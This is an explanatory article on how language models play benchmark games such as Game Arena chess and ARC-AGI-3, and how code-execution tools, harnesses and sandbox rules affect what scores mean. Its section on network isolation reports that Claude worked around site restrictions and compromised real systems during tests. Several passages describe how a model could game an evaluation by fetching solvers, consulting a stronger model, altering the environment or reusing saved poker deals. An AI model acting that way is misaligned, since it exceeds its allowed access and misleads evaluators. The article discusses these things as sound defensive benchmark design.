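# Language models with code-execution tools in game benchmarks: telling the model's reasoning from the tool's computation

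## How a language model plays a benchmark game, and where code execution enters

A game benchmark scores a language model by having it play a game. The model reads and generates text, so software called the harness describes the game to it, reads a move out of its reply and carries that move out. The harness also keeps the model's history and gives it any tools. Games suit this testing because they end in a clear result and, as Google argued in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* in August 2025, become harder as the opponents improve.

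Many models can also write and run programs while they play. A win may then come from the model's own reasoning, a search program it wrote, a chess program somebody else wrote, or help the organisers built into the harness. The final score looks the same in every case, so one has to know what happens within a single turn to tell them apart.

### One turn of chess

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prints the message that a model receives in the chess benchmark of Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other. In the example, taken from late in a real game, Black is to move and has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5, while White has only a king, on h3. The harness writes this position as `8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54` in FEN, a standard notation that describes the board row by row from the top, with digits for runs of empty squares and lowercase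 letters for Black's pieces. The harness lists every move of the game so far below the FEN, partly because some earlier models had trouble reading FEN but coped well with a move list. The message ends with instructions to play the strongest move, reason step by step, and finish with the move in ordinary chess notation.

The model then has to turn the string of characters into a board and work out which moves are legal, since the harness supplies no list. Black has fifteen legal moves here. King to g3 is illegal because it would put the two kings side by side. Next, the model has to look ahead, judge where the candidate moves lead, and choose one. Rook to h5 is checkmate because the rook covers the whole h-file and the black king covers g2, g3 and g4, leaving White's king no escape. How much text the model generates before choosing a move depends partly on its reasoning effort, a setting many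 providers offer for how long a model works before answering.

The harness extracts the move from the model's reply, corrects small notation errors and checks the move against the rules. If the move is legal, the harness plays it, the opponent moves, and the harness sends the model the new position and the updated history. If the move is illegal, the harness tells the model only that it was illegal and asks for another. The model gets three retries and loses the game on the fourth failure.

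Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, and a draw counts as half a win. The organisers use the results to estimate Elo ratings. The wider the gap between two players' ratings, the larger the share of the points the higher-rated player is expected to take. In the pilot, which used models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325 and DeepSeek V3.2 last with 0. The organisers set the weakest model's rating to 0, so these ratings cannot be compared directly with those of human players.

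The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, mostly after the opening. A common error was proposing a move that failed to get the king out of check. A short program that lists legal moves would prevent nearly all such errors, so even a modest tool could change the ranking without changing how well the models judge a position.

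### The same move in three modes

The turn just described is text-only play, in which the model picks each move by generating text and no code runs on its behalf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran all their models this way. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that models in the platform's opening exhibition also could not consult outside programs.

In tool-assisted play, the model still picks each move but may first write code and run it with a code-execution tool, such as a Python interpreter, which returns the output. The code normally runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. At move 54, the model could write a program that stores the board, generates Black's fifteen moves and White's replies to each, and prints the move that gives checkmate by putting White in check with no reply. The program would print "Rh5", and the model would read the output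 and send the move. In a crowded middlegame, the same program could look several moves deep and visit far more positions than the model could write out in words.

The sandbox might also contain a game engine, a specialised program for playing one game or a family of games. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts the chess engine Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions per second, with language models, which by Kelly's account use pattern recognition to narrow down the moves they consider. This contrast holds only when the model plays without tools. A model with a code interpreter can write its own program to calculate moves, and a model with access to Stockfish only has to copy the position into the engine and copy out the engine's move. Both count as tool-assisted play, although the model's contribution is very different in each case.

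*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal abilities, the infrastructure that the system provides, and the code that the model creates while working. Stockfish in the sandbox is part of the infrastructure, while a search routine that the model writes at move 54 is its own code. The simplest such system is a base coding agent, which is a model with a general shell or Python environment and no additions made for the game.

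In program submission, the model writes a program before the match, and the program makes the moves without calling the model again. In chess, for example, any knowledge of rook endings must already be in the code as a rule, a search depth, or a formula that gives each position a value. Fu and colleagues describe the same arrangement in robotics, where a generated program serves as the robot's policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation.

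| Part of the turn | Text-only play | Tool-assisted play | Program submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the board | Harness gives the position; model follows changes in text as it looks ahead | Program, once the model has entered the position correctly | Program |
| Finding legal moves | Model | Program, using rules the model wrote or a library it imported | Program |
| Searching ahead | Model, in its reasoning | Program, as deep as the model sets it | Program, within the time limit |
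| Evaluating positions | Model | A formula in the code, or the model's reading of the output | A formula fixed before the match |
| Choosing the move | Model | Model, which may copy or overrule the program | Program |

The tool-assisted column shows the typical case, but a model with an interpreter may not use it. Real systems also blur the line between a model using code and code playing the game. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) writes search routines in Python and then commits a path of several moves at once, so the code plays that part of the game without the model. Harnesses also differ in what they do for the model. In *LLM Chess* (2025), the model can request a list of legal moves, so it doesn't have to do that row of the table itself, even when it runs no code.

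### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with chess. They added poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and accusation, in February 2026. A poker turn works like a chess turn. The model receives its cards, the bets and the record of earlier hands in the same 100-hand session, and replies with an action. After two illegal actions in a row, the harness checks or folds for it. To reduce the effect of lucky deals, each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, with the seats swapped the second time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the chess table but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most.

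By November 2026 the platform's rating suite had grown to ten games. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 147,015 matches among 39 models from four companies. Their combined rating weights each game equally. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361) and Claude Fable 5.2 (356).

Code execution would help a model much more in some of the ten games than in others, so allowing it would change some of the rankings much more than others. Four in a Row is a solved game in which the first player can force a win, and a program can find that win by searching to the end of the game, without judgement. Checkers is also solved, and ends in a draw with perfect play by both sides. In no-limit poker the opponent's cards are hidden and no exact solution exists, so a program can calculate odds but still needs assumptions about how the opponent bets. In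 Word Association one copy of the model gives clues to another, which leaves little for a program to search.

### ARC-AGI-3

Language models learn from many books and websites about chess and poker. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark removes that advantage. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games that the foundation's own studio invented, without words, numbers or familiar symbols. At each turn the model receives one or more grids of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It responds by pressing one of up to five keys, choosing undo, or clicking a cell. The opening instruction reads "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and gives no rules. The model has to find out what the objects are, what the keys do and what finishes a level. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

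The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human side: 458 members of the public played in a test centre in San Francisco, each seeing a game only once. For every level the baseline *h* is the action count of the median player among those who finished it, or the slower of the two middle players when their number is even. A model that finishes the level in *a* actions receives

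level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A level scores 100% if the model matches the baseline number of actions, 25% if it takes twice as many, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. An unfinished level scores 0%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If a model matches the baseline on levels 1, 2 and 4 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and doesn't finish level 5, its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4)/15, or about 52%. The most it could have scored without finishing level 5 is 10/15, or about 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

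Published descriptions of the formula disagree. Early accounts use the second-best human as the baseline and a ceiling of 100% per level, which ARC Prize has since replaced. The equation in the technical report squares the ceiling along with the ratio, which would allow a maximum of 132%. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives a maximum of 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives the same formula as above.

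For code execution, the definition of an action matters more than the scoring arithmetic. Only inputs that affect the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls. A model with an interpreter can therefore build its own copy of a game, try ten thousand moves in it, and have only the few it plays in the real game counted. But the copy has to be accurate, and the model isn't given the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing a maze game with guards in a harness that offered a sandbox. GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver, added combat rules and moving patrols as it met them, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what the game displayed. ARC Prize treats such results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools", since the human players had no interpreter or scratch pad.

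The score is capped at 1.15, which a model reaches once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. An even shorter route doesn't raise the score. In one run of the code-writing agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 62% of the levels it completed earned the maximum score.

The 135 games fall into three sets. Twenty-five are public, and anyone may study them or build software around them. Fifty-five are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test leading models through the companies' interfaces, which carries some risk of leakage. The remaining 55 are private and used for its prize competition. Scores from different sets are not interchangeable. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its technical report, but as harder than the semi-private ones in its later testing policy.

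### The attribution question

Attribution means deciding how much of a result is due to the model, the tool or the harness. More precisely, it means working out what the score would have been if one part had been different and everything else the same.

Measuring what one part of the system contributes requires specifying both the part and what replaces it. Suppose a model wins with a search program. One comparison removes the interpreter and lets the model play in text by any method. Another keeps the program but has the model work through it line by line in text. The execution gap is the difference in score between running the program and working through it in text. It isolates the interpreter's contribution to carrying out a procedure that somebody has already devised.

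The harness can affect a model's score as much as any tool. ARC Prize, whose policy is to leave code execution off unless it declares otherwise, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses that differed mainly in context retention, the keeping of earlier reasoning or notes for later turns. In the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own methods for preserving reasoning between turns and compacting long conversations. At the highest reasoning effort, the semi-private score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness.

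Removing one part of a system can also lower its score, while removing another raises it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports on Queen, a chess model that joins a small language model to a network taken from the engine Leela Chess Zero. Queen rates 2697. Removing the engine network lowers the rating by 2,183 points to 514, and the remaining language model lost all 32 of its games. Removing the language model raises the rating by 290 points to 2987. However, a chess rating does not measure the language model's ability to put the engine network's judgement into words.

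## Deciding what the score should measure

A benchmark designer has to decide what the score should measure before deciding whether models may run code. In some games, running code changes which ability the leaderboard measures, even if the rules and opponents stay the same. Four in a Row is the clearest example among Game Arena's ten games because it is small and has a known solution.

### Four in a Row by reasoning and by program

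In Four in a Row, also sold as Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to line up four of their own discs in any direction wins. James Allen and Victor Allis solved the game independently in October 1988, as Tromp recounts in *John's Connect Four Playground*.

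Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, calculates that the first player can force a win in 41 plies against the best defence. A ply is one move by one player, so the game nearly fills the 42-cell board. Of the seven possible opening moves, only the centre column wins. Two others lead to a draw, and four lose.

A model playing in text can't follow every sequence of moves that far. It can check for immediate threats, look a few moves ahead and plan with general principles. For example, when six columns of a Connect Four board are full and the seventh is empty, 36 discs have been played, so the first player moves next and will get the first, third and fifth cells of the last column. If one of those cells would complete four in a row for the first player, they can aim to fill the other columns before playing there. Text-only play tests this kind of planning.

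With code, a search can do the planning. The standard method, minimax, tries every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move. The game has 4,531,985,219,092 possible positions, according to both Tromp and Böck, so a practical program needs shortcuts. One is alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. A plain search ten plies deep covers up to 7¹⁰ sequences of moves, or about 282 million. Alpha-beta can get the same answer from about 34,000 if it tries the best moves first. Another shortcut is a transposition table, which stores the value of each position so that the program doesn't repeat the work when a different order of moves leads there.

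Solving the game takes far less computing time than it once did. Tromp spent about 40,000 hours of workstation time on a database of every position after eight plies, which lets a program evaluate any later position within seconds. Böck's alpha-beta search confirmed the first-player win from the empty board in 128 seconds on desktop hardware, and in 9.2 seconds when it could consult a table Böck had built of every position in the game. To build the table, the program generated all reachable positions ply by ply, then worked backwards from the full board. It marked a position as won if some move left the opponent in a lost position, as drawn if the best available move led to a draw, and otherwise as lost. This took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the table fills 89.6 GB.

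A model that can write a good search and run it for a few minutes may therefore play Four in a Row perfectly. If the time limit is shorter, it can store the opening moves in its code. Tromp's web player reads the eight-ply database from a 12-kilobyte compressed file. The model may not have to invent anything, since *Connect 4 Solver* by Pons provides a perfect solver with a tutorial and source code. A model may have learned that code in training, or could look it up from a sandbox with internet access.

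But not every search program plays well. *OptiArena* (2026), a benchmark in which models improve game programs under fixed resource budgets, lists two reference programs for Connect Four. The weaker one uses plain minimax with a preference for the centre column and wins 6% of its games against the calibration opponent. The better one adds alpha-beta pruning, a transposition table, repeated searches at increasing depth and a more detailed formula for judging positions, and wins 18%. So a Connect Four benchmark that allowed code would still separate the models for a while, but by how well they program.

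If the models' programs all played perfectly, the differences in their ratings would disappear. In the Four in a Row ratings that Plomecka and colleagues report, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 994.5 and GPT-5 mini is last with 0. With that gap, the leader should take about 99.7% of the points when the two meet. If both ran a perfect solver from the empty board, whoever moved first would win every game. The platform plays each pair in both seat orders, so each model would win half its games and the gap would be zero. In a tournament that didn't swap seats, the model drawn to move first would win the match.

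### Where code would level the other games

Plomecka and colleagues list which of the platform's games are solved. They also asked 15 AI research scientists to rate how much each game demands of a player on six scales from 0 to 5. The table below shows whether each game is solved and its ratings for search and planning, and adds what a program could plausibly contribute.

| Game | Solved? | Planning demand | What code could do |
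|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Yes, first player wins | 4.50 | Play perfectly |
| Checkers | Yes, a draw | 4.40 | Search deeply enough to avoid most losses |
| Dots and Boxes | Some small boards only | 4.00 | Count chains of boxes and solve late positions |
| Lines of Action | Only up to 6 × 6; the benchmark uses 8 × 8 | 4.67 | List legal moves and search ahead |
| Chess | No, except endings with up to seven pieces | 4.93 | Search ahead and look up endings |
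| Dark Hex (hidden stones) | No | 4.25 | Keep track of where hidden stones could be |
| No-limit poker | No | 2.93 | Calculate odds and approximate a strategy |
| Coin Game (silent teammates) | Not applicable | 3.00 | Plan routes, but not guess a partner's habits |
| Bargaining | No | 2.14 | Value every possible split for one side |
| Word Association | Not applicable | 1.22 | Check clues against a word list |

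In checkers, unlike Four in a Row, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so models that all had a perfect program would each score half a point per game. The known solution covers play from the starting position and is much too large for a model to work out during a match. But an ordinary search program could still turn many losses into draws and bring the ratings closer together.

Code can take over a game even if the game hasn't been solved. Chess engines play far better than people, though chess remains unsolved. Plomecka and colleagues note that specialised programs have also reached superhuman play in no-limit poker without solving it. The planning ratings are therefore a better first guide than the solved column to where code could take over, though they describe what a game demands of a player, not how much an interpreter would help. Some ratings also come from fewer scientists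 than others: all 15 rated chess, but only three rated Lines of Action and the Coin Game.

In Bargaining, two players divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. If the pool holds three books, two hats and one basketball, there are 24 ways to divide it. A program can quickly calculate what each division is worth to its own side, but most models can also do this in text. The hard part is working out the other player's values from their offers and messages, and judging when they will accept. The scientists gave the game 4.14 for reasoning about other people's minds. Word Association scored 4.56 for language, the highest of the ten. A clue-giver must find one word that points a partner to several words on the board without suggesting the wrong ones. The contents of the sandbox matter in this game, because a library that measures word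 similarity could rank possible clues, while a bare interpreter would add little.

These differences affect any combined rating. If ten games have equal weight and code removes the differences between models' scores on two of them, the other eight determine the ranking. A leaderboard that allowed code would depend more on language and negotiation than its list of games suggests.

### The case for text-only play

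In *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the research group Epoch AI explains why it tests models on chess without an engine. It considers the broader significance of chess to be low, but finds the puzzles useful because they plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning, much as more elaborate video-game benchmarks do, and because they are cheap to run, usually needing one model call per position. The best score was below 40% when the benchmark came out in December 2025, which left room for improvement, and Epoch AI can generate harder positions as models improve.

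Giving the model a chess engine would defeat the purpose of these puzzles. Epoch AI creates them by having the engine Stockfish play at a randomly chosen strength, then using Stockfish at full strength to find positions where a single move is best and the weaker player missed it. A filter removes most of the obvious captures. Because the answers come from Stockfish, a model that could run it would mostly be copying them. The only tool Epoch AI describes giving the models is one for submitting the move.

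The same rule applies to the human test. Five chess players, rated between 1700 and 2400, each worked alone on 20 puzzles without an engine or AI. The best two solved 75%. One player accidentally saw the engine's solution to a puzzle, so Epoch AI dropped that puzzle from the player's score. A comparison between people and models is hard to interpret if only one side has an engine. ARC Prize applies the same reasoning to its invented games, whose human testers also had no external tools.

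The conditions for models match those for humans only loosely. Epoch AI's players took roughly two to seven minutes per puzzle on average, while a model may generate up to a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Supporters of tool use can fairly ask why a million tokens of written analysis is acceptable and a 30-line program isn't. The best answer is that the analysis, however long, comes from the model's own reasoning, but giving it means dropping the claim that models and humans face the same conditions.

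A separate argument for testing without tools is that it makes models easier to compare. With tools, a score depends on the processor, the installed libraries and the time limit as well as the model. To compare models directly, ARC Prize gives all of them the same short prompt and no tools. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company's model may still use tools of its own behind the interface, where ARC Prize can't see them. Text-only play doesn't equalise computing effort either. In Game Arena's Four in a Row, Grok 4.7 generated an average of 56,796 tokens per turn and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only 2,999, and their ratings were 466 and 403. A benchmark that allows tools could give every model an identical sandbox, which would remove much of the problem with libraries and processors.

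ARC Prize's main argument in *ARC-AGI-3* is that the score should reflect the model's general intelligence, not the cleverness of people who build a system specially for the benchmark. The foundation wants to know how a model copes with problems that nobody prepared it for. If an engineer studies the games and writes useful strategies into the harness, the engineer has done part of the model's work. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In a less extreme case, the winner of the 2020 competition on ARC Prize's first benchmark solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand.

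ARC Prize also tested the argument directly by hiring researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then running the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, helped enormously in one game and not at all in another. This is good evidence against judging models by harnesses that people have tuned to particular games.

It is weaker evidence against a plain Python interpreter, which contains no knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* counts the choice of tools among the ways a designer can artificially raise scores, and that can happen when somebody picks a maze solver for a benchmark full of mazes. But if the model writes the maze solver itself, the ingenuity is the model's or comes from code it learned in training. A text-only model also learns human chess knowledge in training. The case for withholding a general interpreter therefore has to rest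 on the comparison with people and the wish to measure unaided planning.

Text-only play also leaves a record of that planning. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), models play a form of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board, where pieces stay where they are placed. GPT-5 reads each player's written reasoning and reconstructs the tree of moves the player considered. The models' planning turned out to be short-sighted. If they had run a search program, their text would have shown how they wrote the code, and the search tree would have come from the program.

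A solved game can still be useful for this purpose, and the solver is most useful when the examiner uses it. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) uses Pons's solver both as a perfect opponent in Connect Four and to grade every move a model makes. A model that opens in an edge column turns a won game into a lost one, and the solver detects this even if a weak opponent later lets the model win.

### The case for allowing tools

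People who use models for work often let them run code. A company that wants a delivery schedule doesn't care whether the model worked it out in words. A text-only score can mislead that company, because a model may plan poorly in text and still write excellent search programs, or plan well in text and write poor ones. Even ARC Prize accepts part of this argument. *ARC-AGI-3* says that better harnesses have economic value because they allow more tasks to be automated, and the foundation runs a separate community leaderboard for them, though it doesn't check the scores.

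Those who favor text-only scores reply that hardly anybody needs a model to win at Four in a Row, so the game is useful only if the result helps predict performance on other tasks. Skill at looking ahead in text may carry over to problems that are hard to write as a program, such as planning a negotiation. A model that writes a perfect Four in a Row solver has shown programming ability, which a programming test would measure more directly. The two sides can't settle this by argument, because it depends on how well each kind of score predicts performance on other tasks.

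A second argument is that writing a solver also takes intelligence. The model has to recognise that search suits the game, turn the rules into code, find its own mistakes and make the program fast enough. Human programmers get credit for this work. Allen and Allis, for example, became known for solving Connect Four rather than for winning matches at it. But how much credit the model deserves depends on how much it had to work out. If a tutorial and source code are public, it could write a correct solver largely from memory. An unfamiliar game is a fairer test because the model must discover, or at least encode, new rules before it can use a standard search method.

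To learn how reliably a model can write a good player, benchmark organisers need to have it write many programs, not just run one program in many games. In text-only play, a model makes a new decision at every move, so 80 games contain hundreds of separate decisions. If it instead writes one program to play for it, all 80 games test that program. Two programs without randomness will even repeat the same game move for move unless the organisers vary the starting position. *OptiArena* keeps some of its openings hidden from the models.

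The third argument is that a ban creates an artificial handicap. Nobody judges an accountant by mental arithmetic alone, and a model that uses an interpreter when a problem calls for one is behaving sensibly. OpenAI has raised a related objection to ARC Prize's harness. What counts as part of the model also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. Outside researchers first developed it as an addition to existing models, and OpenAI later built it into o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. Some years ago, a strict rule against outside aids would have excluded the step-by-step reasoning that is now a standard part of text-only play.

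François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, answers that a generally intelligent system should be able to face any new task by itself. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports his reasoning that ordinary people solve these games without instructions or tools, so such a system shouldn't need special help. Schools ban calculators from some exams for a similar reason, to find out whether pupils can do arithmetic. This is a good reason to have a test without tools. A score with tools can't support the claim that a model matches an untrained person under the same conditions, but Chollet's argument doesn't show that such a score is less genuine.

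### Matching the question to the mode of play

Most of this disagreement goes away once the designer states the claim that the score is meant to support. ARC Prize wants to tell the public how close models are to human-level general intelligence, and a score earned with a hand-built harness would not support that claim. A company choosing a system for its staff wants to know what the system can get done, which it can't learn from a test that bans code. Problems arise when somebody uses a score from one mode to answer a question that belongs to another, for instance by citing a win with a search program as proof that a model can plan ahead.

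A designer who cares about two of the questions should run the benchmark in two modes and publish a score for each. Averaging the scores would hide the difference between them, which is the reason to collect both.

| Question | Mode that answers it | Suitable games | Main risk in reading the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model plan unaided? | Text-only play | Solved games with a solver grading each move; newly generated chess puzzles | Models may differ widely in how much text they generate per move |
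| Can it solve the task by any means? | Tool-assisted play | Unfamiliar games, or tasks close to the intended use | The result may come from a library in the sandbox |
| Can it program a player? | Program submission | Games where better programs still win more often, with varied openings | The model may be recalling a published solver |
| How does it compare with people? | The mode closest to what the people were allowed, usually text-only play | Games that people and models both meet for the first time | Time and computing effort still differ |

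## Setting the tool rules and enforcing them

After choosing a mode of play, a designer still has to specify what a model may run. "Tools allowed" could mean a bare Python interpreter for one second per move, or a networked computer with a chess engine for an hour. The rules need to cover whether code runs at all, which libraries the sandbox contains, whether it can reach the internet, how much processor time each move gets, which files survive between moves and games, and what happens when a call fails.

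Settling the tool rules before the first match can avoid expensive reruns. Plomecka and colleagues treat a model with a changed harness as a new entry in the ratings, so it has to play again. After their first release, they re-evaluated eight models under an updated harness, which took 34,725 matches and, going by their spending figures, cost about $420,000.

### Rules in force

Game Arena's first chess event, held from 5 to 7 August 2025, allowed no tools. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025), models could not use third-party tools such as Stockfish and had at most 60 minutes per move. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes the organisers' summary, "no tools, no move validation". The second phrase is slightly misleading, since the harness did reject illegal moves. The platform's later pilot kept the ban. Doerschuk-Tiberi and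 colleagues called every model through its public API, at the provider's default settings, and added no tools or document retrieval.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* leaves code execution off by default and makes any tool opt-in. If ARC Prize enables a tool, it declares this in the test's published configuration file, which also gives the model's name, reasoning level and token limit. A file that lists no tools therefore means that ARC Prize enabled none. Under an opt-out rule, a reader would have to know which tools each provider switched on by default on the day of the test to interpret the same file.

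ARC Prize has looser rules for systems that outside developers build around models and submit for verification.

| Decision | Game Arena chess | ARC Prize tests of leading models | Systems submitted to ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | None | Off unless declared | Allowed |
| Libraries and outside code | None | None unless declared | Allowed if the full solution is public |
| Network | None | Web search off | Internet and commercially available APIs allowed |
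| Time and cost | 60 minutes per move in the first event | $10,000 per run | 12 hours and $10,000 |
| Failures | Loss after three retries | Harness retries invalid structured replies | Developer may have to revise a system that needs manual help |

### Libraries and engines

The installed libraries determine how much of the game the model has to program itself. With a bare interpreter, it has to program all the rules of chess, including castling, promotion and en passant, and a mistake in any of them can make it lose the game. A library such as python-chess lists the legal moves and detects check but leaves the model to judge positions, while an engine judges them as well.

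Google wrote in August 2025 that specialised engines would certainly beat every leading language model. Chessdom reports an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3, the winner of the first event, and an estimated rating of 3000 to enter the main championship for chess engines. If both ratings were on the same scale, o3 could expect to score about one point in 1,900 games against an engine that barely qualified.

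With a gap that large, if the sandbox contains an engine, models that find and run it will beat those that don't, however well either group plays chess. When two models both run it, the result depends on who has White and how long each lets the engine search. The benchmark would then measure whether models find the engine instead of how well they play. The same thing can happen when the task is to write a chess program, because a short script that passes each position to Stockfish satisfies the literal wording of the task.

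An organiser who wants the model's own work has to say so in the task, leave game engines out of the sandbox and stop the model from downloading one. Removing the obvious engine isn't enough if another installed package includes one. Publishing the full list of packages and their versions, or better still the whole sandbox image, lets outsiders look for anything the organiser missed. Plomecka and colleagues already fix the game definitions, prompts and scoring rules for each release of their ratings, and a benchmark with tools should also fix its sandbox for each release.

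### Network access and isolation

ARC Prize keeps web search off because a search query could leak part of a semi-private task. Internet access could also let a model download a published solver, or the harness that ARC Prize released to replay human moves on its public games. The model could even send the position to a stronger model and copy the answer, in which case the score would measure the stronger model's ability.

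ARC Prize allows submitted systems to access the internet and relies on reading their code. Its staff check that a submission doesn't log sensitive information or call unknown APIs, and any outside repository it uses has to be public. They rarely agree to verify a system that would send data to an API they don't trust. This works because the developer has finished the code before the audit. In tool-assisted play, the model writes its code during the game, so the organiser can't audit it beforehand and has to block internet access instead.

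The network block belongs outside the sandbox, on the host machine, where the model's code can't change it. Someone also has to test it before each run by trying to connect from inside the sandbox. A written rule can fail because people misunderstand each other. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this happened between Anthropic and a testing partner, leaving an evaluation environment connected to the internet. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended all live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use.

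A game benchmark loses very little by running offline, since the rules and the position fit in a message. The game server should also run outside the sandbox, so that the model's code can only receive observations from it and send it moves. Any result a model gets by altering the game environment is void.

### Processor time

Game Arena's 60-minute limit covers all the time between the harness's request and the model's reply. For text-only play, it mainly keeps a stalled model from holding up the match. If models could run code, an hour would be generous, since Böck's program needed about two minutes for Four in a Row.

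The benefit of extra computing time depends on the program. Suppose each side in a chess position has 35 legal moves and the model's code evaluates 100,000 positions per second. A plain minimax search three plies deep evaluates 35³, or 42,875, positions in under half a second. Four plies take 15 seconds, five take almost nine minutes, and six take about five hours. Raising the limit from one second to one hour therefore gains two plies. Alpha-beta pruning with ideal move ordering needs only about 86,000 evaluations for six plies, so it can search three plies deeper than plain minimax within the original second. Real move ordering is worse than ideal, but a tight limit still makes the score depend more on how well the model programs, because a looser one lets a crude program partly catch up.

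The limit should apply to processor time inside the sandbox. Elapsed time includes waiting for the provider's servers, which has nothing to do with the model's play, and it doesn't reflect how many cores a program uses. A program that runs on 16 cores for one minute uses 16 minutes of processor time.

A time limit does little to restrict computation when a system can use outside machines. Submissions to ARC Prize must finish within 12 hours in a Kaggle notebook, but ARC Prize expects most competitive entries to send the heavy work to outside computing providers. A developer could rent one machine or a hundred and still meet the deadline. The $10,000 cap on running costs is what limits the computing, and it comes to about $180 per game if all of it goes to the 55 semi-private games. Developers can spend any amount beforehand on training a model.

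### Files that persist

It makes sense to keep the model's files throughout a game, so that a program written on move 1 is still there on move 30, along with any table of positions it has already evaluated. If the harness wiped the sandbox after every move, the model would have to rewrite its program each time and could introduce a new bug. The results would then reflect the model's ability to rewrite code more than its play. What the model remembers in text is a separate setting, which differs between ARC Prize's two harnesses.

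Letting a model keep files between games is riskier. Plomecka and colleagues fit a fixed strength per model to all its matches in a game, which is reasonable when the model's weights and harness stay the same. A model that collects opening analysis and notes on its opponents gets stronger as the tournament goes on, so its rating would depend on the order in which it met them.

In poker, saved files could invalidate the test. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reveal both players' private cards after every hand to help the models learn about each other. A model that saved a 100-hand sequence to a file could recognise the opening hand when the same deals were repeated with the seats swapped, and then know its opponent's cards for the rest of the sequence. Game Arena avoids this because the record a model receives covers only the current 100 hands. A version with a code interpreter would also have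 to clear the disk after every 100 hands.

If the organiser wants to study learning across games, it can keep the files between games and give every model the same opponents in the same order. To compare models with people who saw each game only once, as in ARC-AGI-3, it has to start each game with an empty sandbox.

### Failed calls

If the model's program crashes or runs out of time, that is the model's mistake. The rules can allow another attempt, since programmers often run broken code and learn from the error message. But the new attempt should use only the time left in the original allowance. Otherwise, a model could get unlimited computing time by submitting one slow program after another.

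When the sandbox fails to start or the provider's server doesn't answer, the harness should repeat the call, because the model did nothing wrong. Game Arena's Werewolf harness retries after a server failure, waiting longer each time, but a player whose replies are still unreadable after the permitted retries forfeits the turn. Partly readable replies need a rule as well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes software that requests a new reply when a structured one is invalid and doesn't search the text for something resembling an action. This is sensible in a benchmark that counts actions, because a wrong guess by the harness would count as the model's action.

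Some failures never resolve. ARC Prize finds that timeouts are more common at higher reasoning levels, and when it can't complete a level reliably, it publishes no score for that level and explains why. Plomecka and colleagues exclude matches from harness sessions they marked invalid. Both practices are fair if the criteria are set in advance. An organiser who sees the results before deciding which crashes to excuse can unintentionally favour one model.

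### What a ban on code cannot reach

All these rules govern software that the organiser runs, but the model itself usually runs on its provider's computers. The harness sends the position through an API and receives text back. If the provider offers code execution as an option in the request, the organiser can leave it off, and the organiser's settings will show this. Those settings would not show whether the provider's system ran a tool that the organiser hadn't requested. ARC Prize's policy accordingly describes only its own conduct, saying that it does not enable additional tools behind the model. Game Arena used the same kind of access, so its claim to have tested models without tools can cover only the tools it controlled.

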